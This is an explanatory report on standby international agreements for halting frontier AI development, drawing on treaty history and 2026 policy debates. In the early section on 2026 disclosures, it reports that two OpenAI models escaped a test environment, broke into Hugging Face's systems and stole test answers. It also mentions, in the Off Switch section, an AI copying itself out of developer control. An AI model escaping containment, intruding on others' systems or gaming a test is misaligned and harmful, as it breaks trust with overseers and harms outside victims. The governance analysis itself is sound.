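# Standby agreements for an international AI halt: negotiating the terms in advance and bringing them into force quickly

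## What is a standby halt agreement, and why negotiate one before a halt is wanted?

A standby halt agreement sets out how states would jointly stop the development of the most advanced AI systems, and is negotiated before any of them wants to stop. The main duties begin only when the parties take a later step defined in the agreement. As of December 2026, no states have announced such an agreement. The idea comes from AI safety researchers and, more recently, from staff at AI companies, and it borrows from older treaties on arms and the environment.

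A standby agreement is worth having because evidence that an AI system is dangerous can turn up within days, while negotiating a halt takes longer. In 2026, three disclosures by AI companies came within fifteen weeks. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts the first two, both by Anthropic. On April 7 the company revealed that an unreleased model had learned to exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On June 4 it reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July its rival OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. *More than 1,200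 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had caught and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

Treaties normally take years to negotiate and bring into force. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea was a slow case. Delegates began work on it in 1973 and finished the text in 1982, and it took effect in 1994. If governments began negotiating a halt only after an AI incident had given them a reason to stop, companies could go on training new models for as long as the talks lasted.

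### Halt, slowdown and standby

A halt is a stop to training or developing AI systems above an agreed level. It is binding, meaning that states owe it to each other in law, and verified, meaning that each state has some way of checking the others. A slowdown only limits the rate of progress. The industry has called this "pacing" since the summer of 2026. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take it to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing in September 2026 and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it does not mean halting model training.

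To draft a halt, negotiators have to agree on a line that nobody may cross, but for a slowdown they also need a measure of speed, which the industry does not have. In the joint interview *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht asked whether the standard should be based on what models can do, on how much computing power goes where, or on how companies divide their resources between running present models and building new ones. He had seen little substantive engagement with the question from companies other than Anthropic.

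In a standby agreement, states negotiate the terms in advance, but their main duties begin only when the agreement is activated. The event or finding that permits activation is called the trigger. By contrast, an ordinary treaty's duties usually start as soon as the treaty takes legal effect, and a declaration of good intentions may never bind anyone. A standby agreement also differs from an incident channel, such as a line on which the United States and China could warn each other of a serious AI accident, because a channel creates no duty to stop.

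All of this is diplomatic and legal work. A halt also requires finding the data centres, switching off the right machines and making sure that nobody has restarted them elsewhere, which is mostly engineering. Without a means of checking, states that had signed an agreement could only guess whether the others were complying. If they had excellent monitoring equipment but no agreed terms, they would still have to work out during an emergency what they were monitoring for.

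### The steps in a treaty's life

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out most of the rules for making treaties. A treaty usually passes through five steps, and it can stall at any of them.

Delegates first negotiate the text. They trade drafts, take them back to their governments and return with new instructions. Much of the delay comes from settling definitions, exceptions and what foreign inspectors may do.

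States fix a treaty's final text by adopting it. By default, every state that took part in drafting the text must consent, but at a large conference two thirds of the states voting are enough unless they choose another rule. In a body that works by consensus, each member has a veto. India used its veto in Geneva in 1996 to block the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a ban on all nuclear test explosions. The treaty's supporters had to take the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it that September.

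Then governments sign. Signing most major treaties obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to join, but does not yet commit it to the whole text. A government may hold off on signing to see who else signs, or because an election is near.

Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty, and it usually follows domestic approval. In the United States, the Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the Senate voted it down in 1999. General treaty law sets no deadline for ratification, so a signed treaty can remain unratified for decades.

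A treaty binds the states that have consented to it from the date it enters into force, and its drafters choose the condition for that. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea required sixty ratifications and a further year. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by all 44 states on a list. The United States and China are among those that have not ratified, and the treaty is still not in force thirty years after its adoption. States can avoid some of the delay through provisional application, which means applying all or part of a treaty before it enters into force.

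A treaty between two countries is simpler because the same two governments negotiate, adopt and sign it, but ratification can take just as long. Even after a treaty is in force, a country may still need a national law before an official can order a company to stop a training run.

A standby agreement lets states take as many of these steps as possible before an emergency. The time saved depends on how many they complete. If they have only agreed on a draft, they can skip the negotiation, but the US Senate would still have to vote during the crisis. If they have also ratified the agreement, the only international step left is to activate it.

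### The Off Switch

The best-known version of "prepare first, decide later" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that the present course of AI development will probably end in human extinction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a MIRI research agenda published in May 2025, argued for a global Halt on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. This Halt is wider than the one defined above, since it covers the use of dangerous systems as well as their development, and it might last decades.

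They accepted that the political will for this did not exist, so their main request was the smaller one that humanity "preserve the option to halt". They called this option an Off Switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that a legitimate authority could use to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. The authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. The switch could have several levels, for halts of different lengths or for different kinds of AI work. Building it would not shut anything down. People who did not share MIRI's view of the risks could still support it, because the same monitoring would help against terrorists and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

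Barnett and Scher divide the Halt into three stages. The first is an emergency response, for example to an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's control. The second is a short-term pause of months to years, and the third is a long-term moratorium. They allow that a government might halt before any emergency happens. International agreements become essential during the short-term pause, when states have to specify which activities they forbid, how they will verify compliance, and what follows a violation. A standby agreement would settle much of this in advance.

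Barnett and Scher guessed that building the Off Switch would take months or more if world leaders decided on it tomorrow. MIRI's *Summary* of April 2026 estimates that the infrastructure "could take years". Both are rough estimates for something that has no detailed design. Barnett and Scher's agenda is mainly a list of about 400 research questions, and one of those they marked as most important is what the detailed design of an Off Switch should be. They also asked which parts need long preparation and which could follow at short notice. MIRI has since drafted a model treaty.

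Barnett and Scher write that the ability to stop "should be uncontroversial", and later that winning over key decision makers is the most difficult hurdle of all. These claims can both be true, because hardly anyone objects to having an option in the abstract, but this one requires countries to accept inspections, records of where the chips are, and some outside authority over their most valuable industry now. MIRI's Malo Bourgon told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the world needs the capability to make, verify and enforce agreements to stop, and that "we certainly don't have the political will" to use it yet.

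### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies made a similar request in a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with more than 1,100 signatures and the support of two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, as The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* reported. By mid-September it had nearly 1,400 signatures.

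*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the full text of an open letter whose signers wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research. They warned that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They also wrote that competitive pressure makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

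Amodei signed the statement, as did OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. A rough early count that thezvi quotes gives 546 signers at Anthropic (9.8% of employees), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and DeepMind (1.9%), with percentages based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. The best-known employees signed at a much higher rate. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously absent.

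The signers did not ask for a pause. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of those he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but do want to be able to have one later. Several went further in their own comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, and that it is prudent to build the trust and infrastructure to do it at short notice. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the text too soft. He called "may need" a weasel phrase and said "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security breaches to the end of humanity. The vague wording probably helped attract signers. It also makes the statement weak evidence of support for a standby halt agreement, because it mentions neither a treaty nor a halt, and a signer could want only better monitoring.

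### The main reason and the main doubt

The argument for negotiating early is that it leaves less to settle under pressure. Two governments that start from nothing in a crisis must agree on what counts as forbidden training, who inspects, and what happens to work already under way, while each suspects the other of using the talks to get ahead. If they have already agreed on a text, they only have to decide whether to bring it into force. Early terms may also be fairer, since nobody yet knows which country will be ahead when the halt comes, though that advantage shrinks if one side is confident of its lead.

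Barnett and Scher discuss an alternative in which the United States halts alone and negotiates before others catch up. A domestic halt would be quicker to arrange and would show other governments that Washington was serious. But if the US lead is too short for this, or has vanished, China has to halt at the same time, and that is when terms agreed in advance would help most.

States may lack the motive to conclude a standby agreement, because they rarely finish hard negotiations over something they do not yet want, and there would be no crisis to push the talks along. Even a finished agreement might fail when it was needed. Activation would come when advanced AI looked most powerful, so the leading country would have the most to gain from concluding that the trigger had not quite been met, and the leaders who signed might have left office. Barnett and Scher point out that states gave up little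 immediate gain under most earlier bans, while AI will probably bring large economic and military advantages before its development has to stop. They assume that a halt is politically feasible and do not try to prove it.

This doubt is serious, and drafting an agreement in advance does not resolve it. A prepared text lets governments halt sooner once they have decided to, but does little to persuade them. The case for a standby agreement therefore depends on the chance that some shock changes their minds quickly.

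### Where governments stood in late 2026

In September 2026 the largest governments opposed even slowing AI development. Amodei published his call for pacing on September 12, and Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed with him. The next day President Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He said there could be guardrails but didn't name any. A day later he wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

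Other governments were no more receptive. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) noted that by then Trump had called the push a conspiracy that benefits China, Chinese state media had called it an American strategy of containment, and European governments had ruled out halting AI. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering". In the interview with Leicht and Singer, Scott Singer said he thought this response came from the rivalry with Washington, and that Beijing might change its mind once Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. By September 25, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) was contrasting Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

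A few members of Congress took the other side. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey backed the employees' statement on August 4 in a press release, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). Congress as a whole remained divided and inactive, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged global cooperation unlikely before a major incident.

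These refusals were responses to a proposal to slow down now. A government could in principle reject that and still accept a standby agreement, which is a smaller commitment, but a president who thinks the winner takes everything has little reason to agree to either. The Trump administration's actions that summer were less consistent than Trump's remarks in September. In the two months before the employees' statement, it had used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two of its newest models for several weeks, and had made OpenAI delay the full release of another model. It had published few rules for either decision.

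## How quickly have states reached agreements after a crisis?

A few crises have led to treaties within months. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, governments took 153 days to adopt two conventions on nuclear emergencies. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom took about nine months to agree on a partial ban on nuclear tests. In both cases officials had written down much of the substance before the crisis began. Other crises produced no treaty, and states have agreed on at least one treaty quickly without a crisis.

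The table gives the number of days from the shock to the final text, and from the final text to entry into force. A usable draft is a document that already contained the main terms, even if it was not yet in treaty form. The Cuban missile crisis lasted about two weeks, so the count starts on October 28, 1962, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. The Mine Ban Treaty followed no sudden shock, so its count starts on the day Canada challenged other governments to sign a ban.

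| Starting point | Result | First usable draft | Final text | Entry into force | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 28, 1962 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | August 27, 1962, 62 days before | July 25, 1963 (270 days) | October 10, 1963 (77 days) | Test-ban talks since 1958 and several drafts |
| Three Mile Island, March 28, 1979 | No treaty | None | None | None | Voluntary safety standards, model aid agreements from 1967 |
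| Chernobyl, April 26, 1986 | Convention on early notification | Guidelines of January 1985 | September 26, 1986 (153 days) | October 27, 1986 (31 days) | An international agency, agreements between European neighbours |
| Chernobyl, April 26, 1986 | Convention on assistance | Guidelines of January 1984 | September 26, 1986 (153 days) | February 26, 1987 (153 days) | The same agency, a Nordic agreement of 1963, the 1967 models |
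| Canada's challenge, October 5, 1996 | Mine Ban Treaty | Austrian draft, late 1996 | September 18, 1997 (348 days) | March 1, 1999 (529 days) | A weaker agreement on mines, a campaign since 1992 |
| Fukushima, March 11, 2011 | Non-binding action plan | None for a treaty | September 22, 2011 (195 days) | Not applicable | Both Chernobyl conventions and a 1994 safety convention |

### The two Chernobyl conventions

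A reactor at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government admitted the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. No worldwide treaty required it to warn other countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body that promotes civil nuclear power and inspects nuclear material, already had the United States and the Soviet Union as members and could call them to a meeting.

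The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records the negotiations. On May 21 the agency's Board of Governors asked for two draft agreements, one on warning other states of an accident and one on helping them deal with it. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on July 21 and settled both texts by August 15. The agency's General Conference adopted them on September 26.

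Most of the 153 days were spent waiting. The Board took 25 days to ask for drafts, and the experts first met 61 days later. They finished in 25 days, and the General Conference adopted the result 42 days after that. A complete draft in April would have shortened the experts' meeting in Vienna but not the waits before and after it. States that wanted to halt AI development quickly would therefore need a way to meet and decide at short notice, as well as a draft prepared in advance.

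The experts had many earlier agreements and guidelines to work from. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, a 1987 IAEA article, traces the idea from a 1963 agreement between four Nordic countries and the agency, through model agreements the agency circulated in 1967, to two sets of guidelines in the mid-1980s. The need was also already known. In 1982 the IAEA sent governments a questionnaire, and 44 of 56 countries answered that they might need outside help after a major radiation accident, according to the US Congress's audit office, the GAO (1985).

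The Board told the experts to take the guidelines into account, as the IAEA officials Collins, Emmerson and Ha-Vinh explained in *Intercambio de información y ayuda mutua en casos de emergencia* (1986), and the texts show that they did. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) advised neighbouring states to report any actual or possible release of radioactive material that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". Article 1 of the notification convention uses the same test in nearly the same words.

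The guidelines also listed what a government should report: the facility, the time and nature of the accident, the characteristics of the release, the weather, the results of monitoring, and any protective measures. The convention repeats almost all of this list and adds the assumed cause and the expected behaviour of the release over time. Both documents provide for contact points that other governments can reach at any hour. Soviet and American experts had taken part in the 1984 meetings that produced the guidelines, so both governments were already familiar with these ideas.

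The assistance convention had an even closer predecessor in the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984). States could use the guidelines as a model for regional agreements, or two governments could adopt the terms during an emergency. This makes them one of the nearest precedents for a standby text. They gave the country receiving help overall control of an aid operation, while the leader of the visiting team kept command of its people and equipment. Article 3 of the convention divides authority in the same way. The guidelines' headings on confidentiality, costs, liability, immunities, the end of assistance and disputes also have counterparts in the convention, whose preamble acknowledges the IAEA's earlier work.

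The experts mostly added legal force and reach to the 1985 guidelines. They changed "should" to "shall" and extended coverage from neighbouring countries to any country that a release may physically affect. The notification convention also makes the IAEA responsible for passing on warnings. Sweden's expert said at the final session that it would create binding obligations of a kind that no multilateral agreement had contained before.

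The delegations' hardest dispute was over military accidents. Many wanted the duty to warn to cover nuclear weapons, but until the day before the meeting ended, the American expert had instructions to oppose even an implicit reference to them. The chairman's compromise was an extra article under which states "may notify" nuclear accidents that the duty did not cover. The five nuclear-weapon states later stated that they would voluntarily apply the convention to all their nuclear activities, as Szasz noted in *International Atomic Energy Agency* (2017), a reissue of the conventions' 1986 publication.

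Italy had a different objection and refused to join the consensus on scope. Under the agreed wording, a government had to warn others only if an accident both crossed a border and mattered for safety abroad, and the government responsible for the accident would be the one judging this. Italy wanted a duty to report any significant release. The experts finished on time partly because they left both problems unsolved. (Collins and colleagues give August 8 as the closing date, so "on time" may flatter them by a week.)

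The conventions also needed the consent of only three states, and would enter into force thirty days after receiving it. Three states immediately signed the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) in a form that needed no ratification, and it took effect on October 27. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) had the same threshold but took effect four months later, perhaps because promising to send or receive help raises more legal questions than promising to give warning. Both allowed provisional application, and several governments said on signing that they were willing to use it, according to the IAEA's *Arrangements for Provisional Implementation of the Conventions* (1986).

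Both treaties were still incomplete on these dates. The United States did not ratify either one until September 1988. A treaty on warnings is useful with only three members and becomes more useful as others join. The notification convention now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. But a halt agreed only by three countries without frontier AI companies would not stop any frontier AI development.

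Other treaty work after Chernobyl went much more slowly. States did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers how countries run and regulate their power plants, until June 1994. Even then, its drafters chose what a legal history from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) calls an "incentive convention", under which governments report on their own progress and review each other's reports. Talks on compensation for victims ran from 1988 to 2004. States already had treaties on compensation from 1960 and 1963, but the Soviet Union had joined neither, and the accident exposed gaps in what counted as damage and who could claim for it.

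### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for nearly two weeks the two countries were close to war. The following summer they and the United Kingdom agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The final talks opened in Moscow on July 15, 1963, and the negotiators initialled the treaty ten days later. The three countries' foreign ministers signed it on August 5, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on September 24, and it entered into force on October 10.

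Those ten days came at the end of almost five years of bargaining. The three governments had opened test-ban talks in Geneva on October 31, 1958. Verification was the main obstacle. Instruments could detect an explosion in the air from far away, but scientists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union regarded most such visits as spying.

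In April 1959 President Eisenhower suggested setting the underground problem aside and banning tests in the atmosphere first, but Khrushchev refused. The United States and Britain presented a full draft treaty in April 1961. That September, after the Soviet Union had resumed testing, President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, again offered an atmospheric ban, this time without inspections, but Khrushchev refused that too.

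On August 27, 1962, seven weeks before the Cuban missile crisis began, the United States and Britain submitted two draft test-ban treaties to a disarmament committee in Geneva. One would have banned all nuclear tests and required some on-site inspections. The other would have banned tests everywhere except underground, with no inspections required. The Soviet Union rejected both.

Even after the Cuban missile crisis, the governments first tried for the harder agreement, a ban on all nuclear tests, including underground ones. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. The United States had been asking for eight to ten and came down to seven, but the talks stalled there. Kennedy announced a new round in Moscow on June 10, 1963, and on July 2 Khrushchev said publicly that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman,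 took the partial draft of August 1962 with him, and the central article of the finished treaty follows it closely. The Moscow talks dealt mainly with the remaining issues. Among these, the Americans gave up an exception for peaceful explosions and obtained a right to withdraw.

A prepared draft clearly helped here, since the delegations could hardly have finished in ten days without one. But the draft had been available for two months before the missile crisis, and the Soviet Union then took nearly nine more months to accept its main terms. It is hard to judge how much the crisis contributed to that acceptance. It had frightened both leaders, and they agreed on the Moscow-Washington hotline in June 1963. But Khrushchev's relations with China were also breaking down, the public in many countries was alarmed by fallout, and both superpowers had just completed large series of atmospheric tests.

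The governments agreed on a test ban treaty by dropping the part that needed inspectors. That option would be much less useful for an AI halt, because other countries can detect an atmospheric test with their own instruments, while a training run is harder to detect because it takes place inside a building. France and China also refused to join the test ban, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The treaty could continue without them because its aim was to limit tests by the two largest nuclear powers.

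### Accidents that produced no treaty

A reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down on March 28, 1979. It released little radioactive material, and the damage stayed inside the United States. American regulators changed operator training and emergency planning, and officials elsewhere studied the lessons, none of which required a treaty.

The Three Mile Island accident influenced later treaties. In 1988, Asculai and Collins of the IAEA traced two agency documents, probably the guidelines of 1984 and 1985, to the accident. If those were the documents, the accident led to the drafts, and Chernobyl prompted states to turn them into law. Collins and colleagues had earlier described why governments left the guidance voluntary in between. Officials thought it was good to have but that they would probably never need it, so it often went unused. Some neighbouring European states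 signed agreements with each other from 1977 onwards, but a wider duty to warn came only after Chernobyl.

Fukushima suggests that preparation is not enough to produce a binding agreement quickly. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011, three reactors at the Japanese plant melted down. The accident received the top rating on the international severity scale, the same as Chernobyl. The IAEA was larger and more experienced than in 1986, and it already administered several safety treaties. Its members endorsed an action plan that September, but it was not binding.

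After the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have tightened the rules on reactor design. In February 2015, the convention's members adopted a declaration instead. Governments had a clear cause, an institution and a written proposal, but not enough of them wanted a binding rule. The Chernobyl conventions already covered warning and assistance, and much of Fukushima's fallout had blown over the Pacific. The remaining issue, reactor design, was expensive to address because older reactors might have needed upgrades.

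### A fast treaty without a sudden shock

Landmines had been killing civilians for decades before the Mine Ban Treaty, so no single event explains its timing. In May 1996 governments, working by consensus, had tightened an existing agreement on mines, but campaigners thought the result far too weak. At the end of a conference in Ottawa on October 5, 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised diplomats by inviting governments to return by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban.

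Austria wrote the first draft of the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Governments that supported a ban revised it at meetings over the following months, and delegates completed the text in Oslo on September 18, 1997. They could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote, so no country had a veto. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea and more time to comply, and withdrew from the talks when it got neither. In December, 122 states signed. The treaty took much longer to enter into force than the agreements reached after Chernobyl because it required forty ratifications, followed by a wait of several months.

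A deadline, a willing group of states and a voting rule produced the Mine Ban Treaty quickly, as a disaster might have done. Proceeding this way meant going ahead without the United States, Russia and China, none of which has joined. Campaigners could accept their absence because each additional member cleared its own minefields and destroyed its own stocks, and because a ban might shame countries that stayed outside. An AI halt without the United States or China would leave one of the two leading developers free to continue.

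### Policy windows and the conditions for agreement

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, gives a widely used account of this kind of timing. Kingdon studied why the US federal government takes up some issues and ignores others, and described three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, officials come to see a situation as a problem, often because of a disaster or alarming figures. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals for years, usually without success. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, public mood and pressure from organised groups.

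A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change gives people a chance to connect problems, proposals and politics. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They often have a proposal already and are looking for a problem to attach it to. The window may close within weeks as attention moves elsewhere, which leaves little time to write a proposal from scratch.

Chernobyl fits Kingdon's theory well. The guidelines were ready, the accident drew attention to the lack of a duty to warn, and the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, had an organisation that could offer the guidelines as a solution. However, the theory is about a single national government, and a treaty needs the window to be open in several countries at once. The partial test ban had to wait for Soviet agreement. An AI accident that frightened the US government might seem like an American problem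 to the Chinese government, or the reverse.

In AI policy, people call an event that reveals extreme future risks, without itself being a global catastrophe, a "warning shot". Comparisons of past warning shots suggest that they lead to international agreements when five conditions hold:

- an existing institution can bring states together and draft a text
- the cause of the harm is clear
- the harm crosses borders
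- governments' political incentives favour cooperation
- a workable solution is already available

Chernobyl met all five conditions, while Three Mile Island failed at least one because its harm did not cross borders. COVID-19 spread worldwide, but governments argued over its origin and did not adopt the Pandemic Agreement until 2025. The other treaties that were agreed quickly fit the conditions less well. The missile crisis caused no harm across borders, and the three governments finished their negotiations in Moscow instead of in the standing committee in Geneva, while the Mine Ban Treaty did not follow a warning shot.

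Political incentives are also a doubtful item on such a list, because people usually infer that they were favourable from the fact that states agreed. The remaining conditions are easier to check in advance, and several are poorly met for AI. When two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the cause soon became clear, but the victim was one company, and no international body had the authority to convene governments over the incident.

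In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) drew similar conditions from three other crises, chosen for their variety. Governments intervened heavily in the financial crisis of 2007–08, a loose network of experts responded to the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, and governments largely improvised during the COVID-19 pandemic.

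The response to the 2008 financial crisis has been counted as a success. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies, so they suffered similar harm. Regulators broadly understood how the trouble was spreading, and central banks and finance ministries already had enough authority to act without waiting for every possible objector. In April 2009, some 200 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the leaders of the G20 turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules. The Basel III standards on how much capital banks must hold followed in 2010. The crisis also hurt poorer countries, but they had little say in the response.

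None of these results was a treaty. Basel III takes effect in each country when that country writes it into its own rules, and no state can sue another for failing to do so. The financial crisis is therefore good evidence that existing institutions can coordinate quickly, but we can infer little from it about how fast states will accept binding limits.

WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and encrypted files across the British health service. A security researcher stopped it that evening by registering a web address. Britain later reorganised how it handles cyber emergencies. Little changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues blame on the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or prepared procedures. In the pandemic, the World Health Organization was already in place but could not enforce anything, and disputes over the origin of the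 virus and over experts' advice made a common response harder.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its nature is undeniable, it hurts all the major powers equally, and it falls in a field where experts are respected and institutions already work together. Chernobyl is a partial exception. The Soviet Union suffered the worst damage and was plainly at fault, while the United States suffered very little, yet both supported the conventions. Equal harm may matter less when an agreement requires little of states and helps everyone in the next accident.

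### Did preparation cause the speed?

The texts of the Chernobyl conventions are the best evidence that the earlier guidelines helped. The Board told the drafters to use the guidelines, and whole parts of the conventions match them. This almost certainly saved time, but it is unclear how much. A duty to report an accident is fairly simple, and experts from 62 governments under strong public pressure might have agreed on one in a few months without any guidelines.

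The compensation talks followed the same accident but took until 2004, even though states had far more to start from, including two treaties already in force. The difference was probably due to the subject, since a state gives up little by warning a neighbour, while a liability treaty decides who pays for contaminated farmland hundreds of miles away. Existing treaties can even slow negotiations, because their members must agree to any changes.

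There may also be some reverse causation. Officials tend to write detailed drafts on matters where agreement already looks possible, so a quick treaty may be attributed to the draft when agreement would have been easy without it.

Comparisons built around well-known crises will miss most of the proposals that experts prepared and governments forgot, along with the crises for which a good text was ready but made no difference. The IAEA's model agreements of 1967 went unused for almost two decades before Chernobyl, and governments rejected the partial test ban several times before accepting it, but both are easy to find because they were eventually useful. With perhaps half a dozen cases, each with its own politics, nobody can work out how many days a prepared draft saves.

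The larger problem is that most of these treaties required less than an AI halt would. The Chernobyl conventions made reporting military accidents voluntary. The test ban allowed underground tests, which the superpowers continued for decades. Some of the states with the largest stocks of landmines stayed out of the landmine ban. An AI halt would require the leading countries to stop work that they consider valuable for their economies and armed forces, and to let others verify that they had stopped. The 2013 deal to remove Syria's chemical weapons was both demanding and fast, but Syria accepted it under a threat of American air strikes that nobody could make in the same way against the United States or China.

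Even if preparation mostly explains their speed, the fast treaties took five months to almost a year to reach a final text. During 2026, AI companies released several generations of models in less time than that. A prepared draft might cut the time needed for a halt agreement from years to months. To cut it to days or weeks, governments would need to have adopted the text before the crisis, and preferably ratified it too, which none of the states in these cases had done.

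## What forms can a standby agreement take?

Governments could prepare for a halt without ratifying anything, but the less they finish in advance, the more they have to do in the crisis. Five forms of preparation make a rough ladder, from no legal commitment to almost full commitment:

1. an unofficial model text, written by researchers or campaigners
2. a draft that a government has written but no state has signed
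3. a text that negotiators have agreed on but not signed
4. a signed treaty that still awaits ratification or some other condition
5. a treaty in force whose halt duties stay dormant until the parties activate them

Governments can also act without a treaty. They might reach a political understanding, which has no legal force, or each might in turn impose and announce restrictions on its own developers.

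### Texts that nobody has signed

Several model texts already exist. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals by the campaign group PauseAI, by Tolga Bilge, and by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. All three use a compute threshold, a limit on the calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Miotti and Wasil would start regulating at 10²¹ FLOP and PauseAI at 10²⁵, which is ten thousand times higher. A government that wanted to use a model text in a crisis would first have to choose between such thresholds.

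*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has fifteen articles. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and create an international agency to inspect data centres. Its writers admit that they do not know international law well and that their numbers are guesses. The draft has no article on entry into force, so it does not specify how many states, or which ones, would have to ratify it. It is not a standby agreement, because its bans would apply as soon as it took effect. The writers mention preparing now and stopping later, but advise against it because they think the danger is already clear.

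A model text takes few resources to write and needs nobody's permission. Because no government has joined it, none can withdraw. In a crisis, governments would still have to complete every step from negotiation to ratification, and any of them could block the process by refusing to talk. The text would save the drafters some work, and writing it early exposes gaps, such as a missing entry clause, while there is time to fill them.

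A government draft has usually been argued over and settled within one government. For an AI halt, the defence ministry, the intelligence agencies and the officials responsible for industry would each have to accept terms that limit them. Getting them to agree takes political effort, and a leak could embarrass a government that publicly opposes any slowdown. The next administration can discard the draft. In a crisis, the other governments would still have to accept it or negotiate over it, and any of them could refuse.

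Chatham House cites the Kigali Amendment as an example of a draft that was ready early. The United States led the drafting of this plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate, years before countries agreed on it in 2016. But the negotiators were amending the Montreal Protocol, which already had regular meetings and almost every country as a member, and AI has no comparable treaty.

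If negotiators have already agreed on a text, they can skip the bargaining in a crisis. They may also have initialled it, as the three delegations did in Moscow in July 1963, which fixes the wording without binding anyone. Governments still have to sign and ratify the text, and either side can ask to reopen the terms or refuse to sign. Both sides have to make real concessions in advance to agree on a text. Each also learns what the other would accept, and could use that knowledge if the talks started again.

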